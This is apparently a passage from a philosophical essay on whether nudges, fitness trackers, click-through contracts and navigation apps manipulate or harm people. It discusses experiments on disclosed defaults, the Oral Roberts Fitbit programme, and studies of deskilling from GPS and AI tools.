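| Told afterwards (second form, nothing ticked) | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

These figures are averages over the five treatments. The default had no effect on the overall goal, where more than three-quarters chose comfort whichever form they received. Loewenstein and colleagues rightly emphasise that the default still worked after a warning, but the gap was about two-fifths smaller, and among people warned beforehand the effect was statistically significant for only one individual treatment, dialysis. The result in the last row is harder to explain away, because these people knew that the researchers had ticked the boxes and that other participants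 had received the opposite answers. They also had to enter every answer again, so leaving the boxes alone was no longer the easy option. The first form may have changed how they thought about the treatments.

The warning did not say that anyone wanted participants to choose one answer over the other, which an honest employer or government would have to admit. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) included that admission in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* They gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and let them donate any part of it to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission permits. Students who saw an empty box gave €1.82 on average. Those who saw a button for a preselected €8 donation and another for a different amount gave €2.95. The average was €3.04 when a sentence told students that the preselected amount might influence their decision,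 €2.92 when a sentence told them it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and €2.85 when they saw both sentences.

The researchers had expected some students to resent the warning and give less in protest, but they found no sign of this in the donations or in a questionnaire about anger and threats to freedom. Some groups were small, with only 39 students seeing the sentence about purpose alone and 41 seeing both. Even the comparison between the larger groups doesn't rule out that the warning removed up to about half of the default's effect.

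The latest meta-analysis of such experiments, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), combined 23 publications with 15,855 participants and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 of a standard deviation. Two of the corrections for publication bias reduced this difference to about zero, though a third increased it, and it disappeared when the researchers used only studies that also had a group without any nudge. Some of the disclosures also asked participants outright to help the researchers, so disclosure may not explain all of their effect. About 88% of the results concern defaults, and only two studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. The evidence gives little support to Bovens's prediction about defaults, but it doesn't establish that disclosure makes them stronger.

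Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, doubts that the experiments compare people who know about a nudge with people who don't. In several, about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure they had just seen. Conversely, in one study 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. If many people miss the disclosure and many others notice the default without it, it is not surprising that the groups with and without disclosure behave similarly. A disclosure can also act as a second nudge, and in one experiment it had a larger effect on its own than the default did. In at least one clear exception to the general pattern, the share of people who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50% when researchers disclosed the default for giving.

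### If the effect survives disclosure

Suppose an employer adds a sentence to its enrolment letter: "We have enrolled you because most people leave this setting alone, and we would like you to save more." Suppose also that as many employees stay in the plan as before. The influence is no longer hidden, but it is just as strong. On the hidden-influence account, the default is therefore not manipulative, just as a fully explained advertisement was not, even for an employee who never reads the letter but easily could have.

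Whether that is good news depends on the objection to the default. One employee reads the disclosure, agrees that she ought to save more and stays enrolled. Another puts the letter in a drawer unread and also stays enrolled. Only the first has made a decision, but researchers who count only enrolments cannot distinguish the two. In both cases, disclosure should satisfy someone who objected to concealment, but someone who objected that defaults bypass people's reasoning has as much reason to object to the second case as before.

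This may not matter much for a pension, because the second employee can open the drawer next year and probably wants to be able to retire. The argument is weaker for a dialysis directive, which may take effect when the patient can no longer change her mind. In that case, leaving the box empty seems much better than ticking it in advance and adding a notice.

### The crowded train

Defenders of nudges often reply that some influence of this kind is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and if she gives both figures she has to give one first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. If every arrangement pushes people one way or another, the argument goes, choosing one that pushes them towards something good cannot be manipulative.

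Noggle answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that he will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. Similarly, Noggle argues, using non-rational influence on purpose does not become legitimate merely because people are always subject to some unintended non-rational influence.

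The reply defeats the argument as stated, but it does not show that deliberate nudging is wrong. If Jones had used the same crush to steer a child away from the open door, nobody would complain that he did it on purpose. His bump was wrong because of what he was trying to do to his rival, so an employer who sets a default still has to defend its aim and method. An employer can also sometimes avoid setting a default. The second form in the experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues had no box ticked, and an employer could likewise require new staff to choose one of the boxes. The surgeon has no such alternative, so the defence works better for her than for the employer.

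### Which nudges manipulate

Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. Nudges that only provide information or make it easier to understand seem the least suspect, although choosing what to include can also steer people. Calorie labels, for instance, direct attention to health and away from taste. Most of the dispute is about nudges that rely on biases and mental shortcuts. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, uses non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. On that view, a default that gets someone to save as she had long meant to would probably not be manipulative. Massimo Renzo is stricter, because he thinks a manipulator can also get people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. An employer's default could then be manipulative even if its result was good.

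Legal and political critics are divided in a similar way. Some fear that governments and companies will use nudges for illegitimate ends. Others, including Karen Yeung, object even to well-meant nudges if they deliberately exploit weaknesses in people's thinking. Yeung considers this a form of deception that shows contempt for people as reasoning beings. This second objection has some force against a default that relies on inertia, but very little against one that employees read as advice.

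Several writers, including Sunstein, T. M. Wilkinson, and Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen, argue that a nudge can be justified even if it is manipulative. For pensions, Choi and colleagues found a gain of 0.6% of income, which is less than supporters of automatic enrolment had assumed and so leaves a smaller benefit to weigh against any wrong. But the small gain, and the large number of employees who reject automatic increases, also make it hard to say that anyone controls the employees.

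### Hypernudges

Even a disclosed pension default treats everyone alike, so it may push an employee into saving when she would do better to pay off an expensive debt. The obvious remedy is to personalise the nudge. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) describes what happens when a company does this continuously, using large amounts of data. It compares a speed hump, which slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver, with Google Maps, which suggests a route, tracks where the driver goes, and suggests another route if she ignores the first. A hypernudge uses data about a person to keep changing the choices she sees. The company can also store the data for other uses, and it uses trends across the whole population to adjust what each person sees.

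Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback, and argues that personalisation alone is not enough to make one. American school districts, for example, have texted students different reminders about their student aid applications, depending on whether they had started, half finished or completed the form. This needs only a short computer script and periodic messages.

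Yeung calls such systems extraordinarily powerful, but she argues from their design and does not measure their effects. The field experiments on targeted advertising found mostly small effects. Still, the pension research suggests why a system that keeps adjusting might achieve more than a fixed default. The effect of automatic enrolment fades as people catch up, opt out and change jobs, and a company that saw this happening could respond to each person.

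The findings on disclosure apply only partly to hypernudges. Michaelsen proposes that, to counter manipulation, people need to know that a nudge is present and what it aims at. A company could disclose both for a hypernudge in general terms, and there is no particular reason to expect that this would weaken its effect. But the notices in the experiments described one fixed setting that the participant could see. The way a hypernudge steers a user may change from day to day, so a single notice cannot keep her informed of it, and much of the steering would remain covert. Yeung concludes that notice and consent do not settle whether such systems are legitimate.

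A hypernudge is also harder to refuse. An employee can opt out of a pension plan with one form, but a user who ignores a suggestion soon receives another that takes her refusal into account. According to Mills, the burdens hypernudges may create include the effort of avoiding them, the effort of understanding them, and being experimented on. Facebook, for example, altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people without telling them, to test whether emotions spread between users. Google Maps' persistence is usually welcome because the driver chose the destination, but an online shop that adapts in the same way is trying to make a sale, even if the customer did not come to buy anything.

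The argument from unavoidability justifies less here than it does in a cafeteria. A search engine has to put some result at the top of the page, but it does not have to put paid listings there or rearrange the page around what it knows about each person. The scale also differs, since a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, as Yeung points out, while Facebook can change what millions of people see at once. Benn and Lazar raised this structural objection to targeted advertising, and it would apply even if everyone affected had read and understood a notice.

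## Fitness trackers at a university and a primary school

In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the legal scholar Frischmann and the philosopher Selinger describe a university's graded exercise requirement and a programme for much younger children. The university's students know what it wants, how it measures them and what they lose if they fall short, so the requirement does not rely on inattention, as even a disclosed pension default does to some extent. Frischmann and Selinger use both cases in their argument about techno-social engineering, their term for processes in which technologies and social forces together shape how people think, perceive and act. They think that well-meaning teachers can engineer students in this way without manipulating them, and that the results may still be bad.

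### Fitbits at Oral Roberts University

Oral Roberts University, an evangelical university in Tulsa, Oklahoma, has made fitness part of its education since it opened in 1965. Students used to keep a journal in which they converted their exercise into points. According to the Daily Herald, a ten-minute mile earned about three and a half points, and a student needed 30 to 50 points a week. In the autumn of 2015 the university began requiring new students to wear a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps. The $150 model they bought also measures heart rate. The weekly target was 150 minutes of raised heart rate, and the daily target was 10,000 steps. The results went directly into the university's online gradebook and counted for up to 20% of the physical education grade. Students take physical education every semester, so they wear the device for their whole time at the university.

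The university disclosed most of what a critic would want to know. Its provost told the International Business Times that students authorised the transfer of only their steps and active minutes. Staff would design a different programme for anyone unable to meet the targets, and students could opt out if they accepted a slightly lower grade. The university wanted fit students and more accurate records, and expected to save faculty hundreds of hours of copying out journals. The College Fix's *University forces students to wear Fitbits* adds that the required model had no GPS, and that the chief information officer planned to use the data to study the connection between exercise and academic success.

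Privacy campaigners hardly objected. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found the programme "a little bit on the creepy side" but mainly advised the university to delete the data after grading. He doubted that a large public university could do the same. Some public universities have since come fairly close, at least in single courses. An online fitness course at the public Auburn University (2023) set students a target of 42,000 steps for a practice week, "all or nothing".

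It is less clear how free the Oral Roberts students were to refuse. In the announcement as Charisma News reprinted it, all incoming students "will be tracking" their fitness with a Fitbit. The version on the website of Oral Roberts University (2016) now gives them "the option". Yet the university's *Syllabus for HPE 155—Health Fitness* (2024) lists a Fitbit as required material and awards 100 of the course's 670 points for activity recorded on it.

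Little of this counts as manipulation. Students could see the influence, and the university announced its purposes. The grade puts pressure on students, but so does every graded course, and a definition of manipulation that included this pressure would also include essay deadlines. Klenk's indifference account might apply if the university had wanted students to take the steps without caring whether they saw a reason to, but the same course includes lectures on heart disease, nutrition and stress.

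### Watches for bedtime and bathtime

The second case concerns Frischmann's son, a story Frischmann first told in an article on the same theme. The boy, who was in first grade, came home excited that he had "won" a new watch for gym class. The school district explained in a letter that it had received a $1.5 million federal grant for physical education and was selecting groups of pupils at random to wear activity watches, both to assess what the grant achieved and to motivate children to be active for 60 minutes a day. Each child would wear the watch for nine days, including in bed and in the shower. Families would then receive a report, and the district would use the group's combined results as baseline data. Other districts collected data for such grants in a similar way. The Cleveland Metropolitan School District, for example, had its youngest pupils wear pedometers for four consecutive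 days and older ones for seven.

Frischmann "went ballistic". The letter did not ask for consent, mention a way to opt out, or explain who would see the data. The district had not put the programme through the kind of ethics review that universities require for research on people. His friends in the town whose children had been selected had all let them take part. He kept his son out, after a long explanation that was hard on both of them, and wrote to the superintendent about a "child surveillance program". Nobody had called it that before, and the phrase made officials stop and think. But very little changed, because they concluded that better disclosure and informed consent would solve the problem.

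The charge of manipulation has some merit here. The district picked children by chance, but the boy believed he had won something, and his excitement made it harder for his father to refuse. The letter presented participation as settled. A parent who objected had to disappoint a child whose friends were taking part, and then have an awkward conversation with the school. Opting out of a nudge is supposed to be much easier than this. But Frischmann goes too far when he compares the letter to a scam email. The letter was truthful about what the watches were for, and he does not report what the teacher said to make the boy think he had won.

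A consent form and a less exciting announcement in class would remove most of what was manipulative about the programme, but Frischmann (2016) argues in *Thoughts on Techno-Social Engineering of Humans and the Freedom to Be Off* that they would leave the worst part untouched. He takes manipulation to mean covert engineering with ulterior motives, and says the concept "captures a set of risks and harms but ignores others". An environment that openly shapes people's beliefs and preferences every day may make them more robotic without manipulating them. He also thinks the fear of manipulation draws attention to procedure, such as whether anyone signed a form, and away from what the programme does to the people in it.

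### What an open programme can still do

Students may lose practice in judgment when a tracker replaces a journal. A student who keeps a journal has to decide what to record and how it will look to her instructor. If she jogged for 21 minutes, she can write 21, round down to 20, or claim 25. Frischmann and Selinger admit that this tempts students to lie, but they think that deciding how to present oneself to others is an ordinary part of life that young people need to practise. A Fitbit records exercise automatically, so students don't make these choices. Frischmann and Selinger compare this with research in which students who took lecture notes by hand seemed to understand more than those who typed, apparently because they could not write everything down and had to choose.

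This is the weakest of Frischmann and Selinger's complaints. They cite no study of fitness journals, and the journal at Oral Roberts consisted largely of arithmetic. When the university announced the change on Facebook, one former student commented that there would be no more lying about points and added the hashtag "wealldid". Inventing points involves judgment of a kind, but hardly a kind that a university needs to protect. They make a better practical suggestion, which is to keep the tracker and ask students to write about what its data include and leave out. A graduate course at Oral Roberts University (2016) already did something similar. Students had to choose a personal goal, explain it and keep a log, as well as average 10,000 steps a day. The aims of an undergraduate course at Oral Roberts University (2018) included the step average but no log.

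Their second complaint is about surveillance creep, the gradual spread of surveillance to new settings, kinds of data or uses. It is a form of function creep, in which a tool made for one purpose ends up serving another. The American driver's licence, for instance, began as proof that someone could legally drive, but people now also show it to buy alcohol or board a plane.

The later history of the Oral Roberts data fits this description quite well. Gillula had advised deleting the data as soon as the students had been graded, but in 2018 researchers at the university publicly posted the Fitbit activity and grades of 581 freshmen (Broaddus, Jaquis and colleagues, 2018). *The Influence of Chronotype and Grit on Lifestyle and Physical Activity* (Allee, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) combined the step counts of 431 students with questionnaires about their perseverance and whether they were morning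 people. *Association of Accelerometer-Measured Physical Activity With College Student Success and Retention* (Bloom, Chen and colleagues, 2024) linked the steps of 4,643 students who had started between 2015 and 2022 to their grades, whether they stayed enrolled, and how much their financial aid forms implied their families could pay.

In the university's defence, it had said in 2016 that it would study exercise and academic success, so this use of the data was no secret. An ethics board approved the study by Allee and colleagues, which included only students who opted in. More than 95% did. Inertia can explain why people stay in a pension scheme that enrols them by default, but it cannot explain this figure, because students who did nothing were left out. But the checkboxes that gave researchers access also let the university transfer step counts to the gradebook automatically, and every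 student on the course had to record steps anyway. Agreeing was therefore probably less trouble than refusing, so the high figure is weak evidence that students cared about the research or had thought about it.

Surveillance can also expand by changing what people are willing to accept. Frischmann and Selinger worry most that children who wear the watches will come to see constant monitoring as normal, and will later accept it from an employer or an insurer. Frischmann imagines a school board that, after a few successful years of activity watches, proposes adding a sensor that measures pupils' brain activity and shows how attentive they are. Families used to the watches would accept this much more readily than families who had never seen one. Each new device might seem reasonable by the standards people hold at the time, but the earlier devices would have helped to set those standards. If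 so, consent would justify the brain sensor less than it seems to, because the district would have produced some of the willingness that it then cites as permission.

Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge that whether this happens is an empirical question. They suspect that college students may be discerning enough to resist, but are less confident about six-year-olds. Nine days with a watch might have no lasting effect, or might teach a child to dislike being monitored. Because the district selected pupils at random, it could have tested this by comparing the attitudes of pupils who had worn the watch with those of pupils still waiting for one.

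### When the number replaces the value

A tracker may also change what its wearer means by being healthy. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture and uses the Fitbit as an example. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White 2024) sets out Nguyen's account in four steps. A person begins with a value that is rich and hard to define, such as health, which includes sleep, food, freedom from stress and much else. She then encounters a simplified version of it, usually a number. This version gradually replaces the original value in her reasoning and motivation, and her life gets worse as a result.

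The third step is the most important. A step count is clear, it changes as she watches, and she always knows whether she has succeeded, which she can never quite know about her health. Nguyen thinks that games are attractive for the same reason, and that apps with scores and targets bring this "fantasy of value clarity" into ordinary life. Someone drawn in by it might pace her bedroom at midnight to reach 10,000 steps when she would be better off asleep. White cites research on exercise games in which players found ways to drive up the step counter without exercising, which makes no sense if they still wanted what the steps were supposed to measure.

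If capture lasts, it can lead to what Nguyen calls value collapse. People attend to what they value, and an explicit value such as a step count sharply limits what seems to deserve attention. Experiences that could show someone her idea of health is too narrow mostly fall outside those limits, so she has little reason to notice them. Suppose she gives up swimming because it adds nothing to her step count. She also loses the pleasure that might have reminded her why she wanted to be fit and led her to question the count.

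White uses this idea to reject what he calls the control argument, a common complaint that apps and advertisements capture people's attention automatically, so users cannot help what they look at or do. He replies that most online advertising fails, which is consistent with the field experiments on targeting. He adds that psychologists have moved away from a strict division between attention that people direct and attention that the environment captures, because past rewards and present motives also affect what people notice. In his view, people whose values have collapsed can still attend to other things but are no longer motivated to. This account fits the Fitbit much better than the control argument does, since no one thinks a wristband compels people to walk.

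His evidence for the mechanism is less convincing. In one experiment, participants learned to associate a colour with money. Later, when the colour had become irrelevant, it still slowed their search for something else. White concedes that a cash reward is not quite a value and that a laboratory task is very different from life online. He does not mention another problem, which is that the colour distracted participants from a task they were trying to do. That looks more like the loss of control he rejects than a lack of interest in looking elsewhere.

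Nguyen's fourth step is also open to question, because it assumes that rich values are better than simple ones. A student who has never thought about her health may be better off with a crude target than with none. Using a number also doesn't mean being captured by it. Someone who walks 10,000 steps a day for the grade and stops wearing her Fitbit over the summer has kept her own view of what matters. At Oral Roberts, the evidence of capture is clearer in the syllabus than in the students, because the syllabus lists 10,000 steps a day as a learning outcome alongside understanding how fitness works. But even in the syllabus, most of the marks are for quizzes and practical sessions.

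### Do trackers change motivation?

The University of Birmingham (2017) describes research led by Victoria Goodyear on pupils who wore Fitbits. Daily step and calorie targets encouraged the pupils to be more active at first, but they then began comparing themselves with one another. They came to find the 10,000-step goal too prescriptive and did not want teachers to set such targets, because of the extra pressure and stress. This supports Frischmann and Selinger's unease about compulsory tracking, but it is also some evidence against value capture, because the pupils could see what was wrong with the step goal.

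The Oral Roberts studies are larger but provide less evidence about motivation. The 431 students studied by Allee and colleagues averaged 10,939 steps a day, with 10,227 for women and 12,043 for men. The women's average is so close to the 10,000-step target that the grade may well have influenced it. But step counts still varied widely (a standard deviation of about 2,100), so many women must have averaged less than 10,000 even though they lost marks for it. The figures cannot show whether the Fitbit made anyone more active, let alone keener on exercise, because there was no comparison group and no record of how much the students walked before or after the course.

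Bloom and colleagues found that students who took more steps had higher grades and were more likely to return for the spring semester. They suggest that more activity may improve academic performance. It may, but conscientious students probably walk and study more, and the steps earned marks in a course that presumably counted towards the average. Broaddus and colleagues' earlier study of the 581 freshmen found a similar correlation and has the same weakness. When the university declared the programme a success after 18 months, the Associated Press' *ORU students log 3 billion steps on Fitbit devices* (2017) mentioned the time the programme had saved and the 3 billion steps. Neither shows whether students will keep exercising once they are no longer graded on it.

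Experience with adults gives further reason for doubt. Frischmann and Selinger cite Gordon Hull and Frank Pasquale, who argue that corporate wellness programmes, many of which use trackers, have routinely failed to improve health or reduce medical costs. Hull and Pasquale conclude that employers keep the programmes to train workers to regard illness as their own fault and as a cost to the company. If they are right, the programmes have an ulterior purpose after all, and the concept of manipulation applies to them. But companies may also keep buying programmes that do not work because vendors are good at selling them.

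### Shaping, teaching and wronging

All education shapes what people want. A gym teacher who gets children to enjoy running has changed their preferences, and parents thank her for it. Oral Roberts is far from the only university that requires exercise, as Safo (2016) notes in *Schools fight back against the freshman 15*. Frischmann accepts that every society engineers its members and that the results can be good or bad, so a tracker cannot be objectionable merely because it shapes people.

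A better objection is that nobody at the school had decided to teach children to accept surveillance. The district taught fitness openly, and parents who disagreed with its methods could argue about them. If Frischmann and Selinger are right, the district also taught children that it is normal for people in authority to monitor them day and night. They call this a hidden curriculum, and ask readers to imagine the uproar if the district had announced it. The lesson had never occurred to officials, so they weren't concealing it, but parents still had no chance to contest it. A consent form that covered only data and privacy would not have given them one. Frischmann proposes bringing the lesson into the open by teaching pupils about the watches, including who receives the data and what those organisations might do with it.

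The objection also applies to much of ordinary schooling. Schools have long taught children to obey bells and care about marks, often without anyone choosing these as aims. A student who came to university because she loved history and now cares only about her grade average has undergone value capture without any device. Frischmann and Selinger could accept this and say that schools should examine those habits too. But children also wear the watches at home, and the watches may prepare them to accept monitoring by organisations with much less interest in their welfare than a school has.

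It is harder to say that anyone is wronged when an adult buys a tracker, understands what it does and ends up caring only about steps. If Nguyen is right, the buyer's life has become worse, but nobody deceived or pressured her, and people can make their own lives worse without being wronged. The manufacturer might share the blame if it knew its display had this effect and kept the display because it sold wristbands. A university that grades students on their step counts is more to blame, because the students did not choose the measure and the university promises to educate the whole person.

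White's account also suggests an objection that does not require a wrongdoer. When a few companies supply the measures that millions of people use, they gain considerable power over what it means to be healthy or successful. This is close to Benn and Lazar's structural objection to targeted advertising, except that the power is over people's standards as well as their choices. Someone who notices that her idea of health has narrowed can take off her wristband, but her university and her employer may keep judging her fitness by the same measure.

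## Online contracts and navigation apps: people made programmable

Almost everyone who uses the internet has clicked "I agree" under a contract without reading it, and many of them follow directions from a phone to get around. Frischmann and Selinger treat both habits as steps towards programmability, the condition of people who respond to designed prompts as predictably as simple machines do. Neither habit depends on secrecy, and most people regard both as conveniences, so they are good cases for asking whether an influence can harm people without manipulating them.

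### Contracts that nobody reads

In the traditional picture of a contract, two parties bargain until both accept the terms. Online, a company writes the terms and puts them behind a link, and the user can either click a button to accept them all or go without the service. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, whose research Frischmann cites, found that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and most of those people read only a small part of it.

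People who don't read these contracts are behaving sensibly. Suppose a woman meets 100 of them in a year and each would take 20 minutes to read. Reading them all would take more than 33 hours, and she could not change the terms. Clicking gets her what she came for at once. Frischmann and Selinger emphasise that clicking without reading is rational almost every time, whatever the contract contains. After enough repetitions, she no longer decides whether to read and just clicks when she sees the button.

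The button for accepting an online contract dates from boxed software that would not load until the customer clicked to accept a licence. American courts have generally upheld such agreements, as long as the company makes the terms conspicuous. In 2002 an appeals court found that Netscape's customers could not reasonably have known of licence terms visible only by scrolling to the next screen. Beyond meeting such requirements, designers mainly want to save the customer time and effort. Frischmann and Selinger compare them to Frederick Taylor, who studied factory workers' movements in minute detail to make the workers more productive. They suspect that web designers' studies of clicks and eye movements shaped the contract page in a similar way. But they found very little published research on contract pages and relied on general works about web design and conversations with people in the industry,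 so the comparison remains a hypothesis.

The same button has since spread to phones and televisions. A smart television may have a microphone in a room where a whole family talks, so its privacy policy deserves more thought than the terms of a news website. Yet someone who opens the policy and sees that she is on page 1 of 50 will probably go back and accept it, just as she would accept the website's terms.

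One objection is that people never read insurance policies or mortgages either. Frischmann and Selinger reply that people can think about a contract without reading it. A couple taking out a mortgage may skip the small print, but they think hard about how much they are borrowing. An online service often costs no money, and the user instead gives up data and legal rights in terms she hasn't read, so nothing prompts her to deliberate. This is a good reply for free services, but, as Frischmann and Selinger accept, it doesn't apply to someone buying a sofa online, who presumably thinks about the price as she would in a shop.

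Other people told Frischmann and Selinger that they had decided long ago to click through contracts quickly and rely on courts, journalists and other users to expose outrageous terms. The two doubt that most people ever decided this, since those they asked could not recall when. This is a weak reason, because hardly anyone remembers deciding to trust restaurant kitchens, but the trust is reasonable if inspectors do their job. Their better reply is that courts and journalists catch only some of the worst terms.

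Their most worrying claim is that clicking through contracts without thinking makes people less inclined to deliberate elsewhere. Frischmann admitted in 2016 that he had no evidence for this beyond anecdotes and informal surveys of students and audiences, and the 2018 book still lists such claims as needing tests. Research on licences does establish the narrower claim that nearly everyone responds to these contracts in the same way.

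### Following directions

A navigation app seems to leave its user in charge, because she chooses the destination and only follows instructions on the way. Frischmann and Selinger begin with an extreme version of this guidance. Max Pfeiffer, a researcher at the University of Hanover, steered students through a park by sending electrical current to a leg muscle, which turned them left or right. He hoped to free people from staring at maps on their phones, but most of his volunteers wanted to use the freedom to check their email as they walked.

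An ordinary navigation app does much of the same thinking for the user without controlling her legs. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would say it can become part of her mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Frischmann and Selinger accept this theory for the sake of argument, but ask who is doing the thinking. Otto's notebook is not designed to let anyone else take part in his thinking, whereas a company decides which routes an app suggests and can change them at any time. One of the two men, after talking to taxi drivers, concluded that his app was probably sending him down certain roads to collect traffic data. If he was right, the company had an ulterior purpose and may have manipulated him. But even an app that always suggests the best route for the driver makes a choice she would otherwise have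 made herself.

People have always delegated tasks to tools and to each other, and Frischmann and Selinger do not object to tools in general. A blind person who has mastered a cane feels the street through it, and an experienced driver handles her car almost as if it were part of her body. But Frischmann and Selinger point out that tools differ in how much they leave to the user. A traveller with a paper map still has to work out where she is and choose a route, while a phone does both for her.

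They also list what people may give up when they delegate. Someone who hands over a task takes less part in it, understands it less, has a weaker claim to credit if it goes well, and may eventually forget how to do it. These losses are often worth accepting, as when an ambulance driver uses an app in an unfamiliar town. People have delegated tasks for so long that a general complaint about tools fails, but that history is no guide to which skills are worth keeping.

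### A Turing test for people

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine was intelligent by whether an observer reading typed answers could tell it from a human. Frischmann and Selinger reverse this test to identify cases that need a closer look. They ask whether an observer could tell people from simple machines, meaning devices that are programmed and fully predictable.

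Frischmann and Selinger's test has two steps. The first is to find out, by a real experiment or a thought experiment, whether people in a particular environment behave like simple machines. If they do, that is only a reason for caution. The second step is to ask whether the environment is bad for them. The answer depends on the capacity involved, and Frischmann and Selinger work through four capacities.

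| Capacity | How people usually differ from simple machines | What it means if an observer cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | People are slower and make mistakes | The person has a rare and useful skill |
| Producing random numbers | People avoid repeats and have favourite numbers | The person has an odd ability of no obvious importance |
| Rationality | Context, bias and principle affect people's choices | Something important may be missing |
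| Common sense | People share everyday knowledge and can improvise | Something important may be missing |

Frischmann and Selinger worry that people can be too rational, in the narrow sense of choosing whatever best achieves their goals. In their rationality test, a computer sets problems on which people are known to depart from this standard. People's answers usually show that they are human, because the wording influences them or because they care what a choice would express. On a contract page, however, people click to accept just as a machine programmed to save time would, so the test can't tell them apart. Frischmann and Selinger haven't run the experiment formally but are confident of the result.

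Frischmann and Selinger then imagine that a government nudges workers so effectively that everyone in a workplace makes the efficient choice. Productivity and safety improve, and nobody is forced to work there. How worrying this is depends largely on whether the workers act like machines only on the job or also at home. Even a lasting change might not be bad, they concede, because people may benefit from making better decisions. They are right to hesitate, because the irrational choices that distinguish people from machines include harmful ones, such as gambling away the rent, as well as admirable ones, such as keeping a promise at a loss.

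They use "common sense" to mean the everyday knowledge and abilities that nearly all adults share. They imagine Alice, who falls asleep in a taxi and gets out at the wrong address. She could read the street signs, judge whether the area was safe and ask someone the way. When one of them put the case to people on Facebook and Twitter, many suggested that she order an Uber. Several people commented before anyone expressed surprise that nobody had suggested asking for help.

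Frischmann and Selinger argue that people develop common sense by facing the same problems and sharing what works. If a device solves a problem for everyone, people are less likely to develop their own solutions. If devices solved every everyday problem, people would lack the part of common sense that consists in solving them. It is far-fetched that devices would solve every such problem, because new technology also creates new ones. A reviewer of their work made this point from experience. Her mother never drove on highways, but she takes long trips that she would not risk without GPS, and these may develop her common sense in a different way.

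People also behave as predictably as machines in harmless routines, such as stopping at red lights or exchanging scripted greetings. The test has a second step for this reason, and Frischmann and Selinger say explicitly that following a script can be perfectly reasonable. The test as a whole therefore doesn't condemn harmless routine. But its result depends almost entirely on the second step, for which they offer good questions but no clear standard, so two people can agree that everybody clicks "I agree" and still disagree about whether it matters.

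### Do skills fade?

These environments would be easier to judge if researchers knew whether people lose the abilities they stop using. For navigation, there is some evidence that they do. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, had 50 regular drivers find their way through virtual environments without GPS. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory, and this did not seem to be because people with a poor sense of direction use GPS more. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime. A claim of lasting loss needs this kind of evidence, but 13 people is a very small sample, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to use GPS or do without it.

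A study of doctors raises a similar concern about a skill that matters more. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot bowel growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is too short to show whether it would last. The doctors were using AI for other patients throughout the second period, and they might recover quickly if they stopped.

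Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of cause and effect, though over shorter periods. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary AI chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A second version, which gave hints that teachers had helped to design, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the loss on the exam.

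*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports something similar among adults. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers who had used AI averaged 50%, while the others averaged 67%. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

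The students and developers failed to learn something, whereas the doctors may have lost a skill they already had. None of these studies tested people again after they had spent some time working without the tool, so they can't show that a loss is lasting. Each also measured performance on only one kind of task. The studies support Frischmann and Selinger's concern that people who delegate a task get worse at it, but not the broader suggestion that delegation makes people machine-like in the rest of their lives.

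Even a real loss may be worth accepting if it frees attention for better things. The columnist David Brooks described the relief of no longer having to memorise routes as "nirvana". Frischmann and Selinger concede that a person who thinks about something else while a device guides her may have extended her mind, but reply that others may claim the time she saves. Riggio (2018) shares this worry in *Humanity's Halting Problem*, a review of their book. He read most of the book on the subway to work, and fears that commuters in self-driving cars will have to spend the journey in online meetings.

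That could happen, but it is an objection to employers more than to the device. A father who uses an app so he can talk to his children in the car has probably given up little that he would miss. The argument is much weaker for the doctors, because their patients need them to see the growth when the software misses it or is unavailable.

### A harm without a manipulator

For the sake of argument, Frischmann and Selinger assume that the terms of every online contract are fair and favour the consumer. The company might also hide nothing, label the link and the button clearly, and want only to let the customer start using the service quickly, which she wants too. She would then click for her own reasons. If Frischmann and Selinger are right, she would still lose something, because each contract gives her more practice in agreeing without thought and less in asking what she is agreeing to.

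The harm comes from repetition, which trains her regardless of what the company intends or what she knows. Disclosure would not prevent it, since a person can form a habit while knowing that she is forming it. Better motives would not prevent it either, because a public library that put the same button in front of its catalogue would train its readers in the same way. Frischmann and Selinger therefore make no claim about what designers intend.

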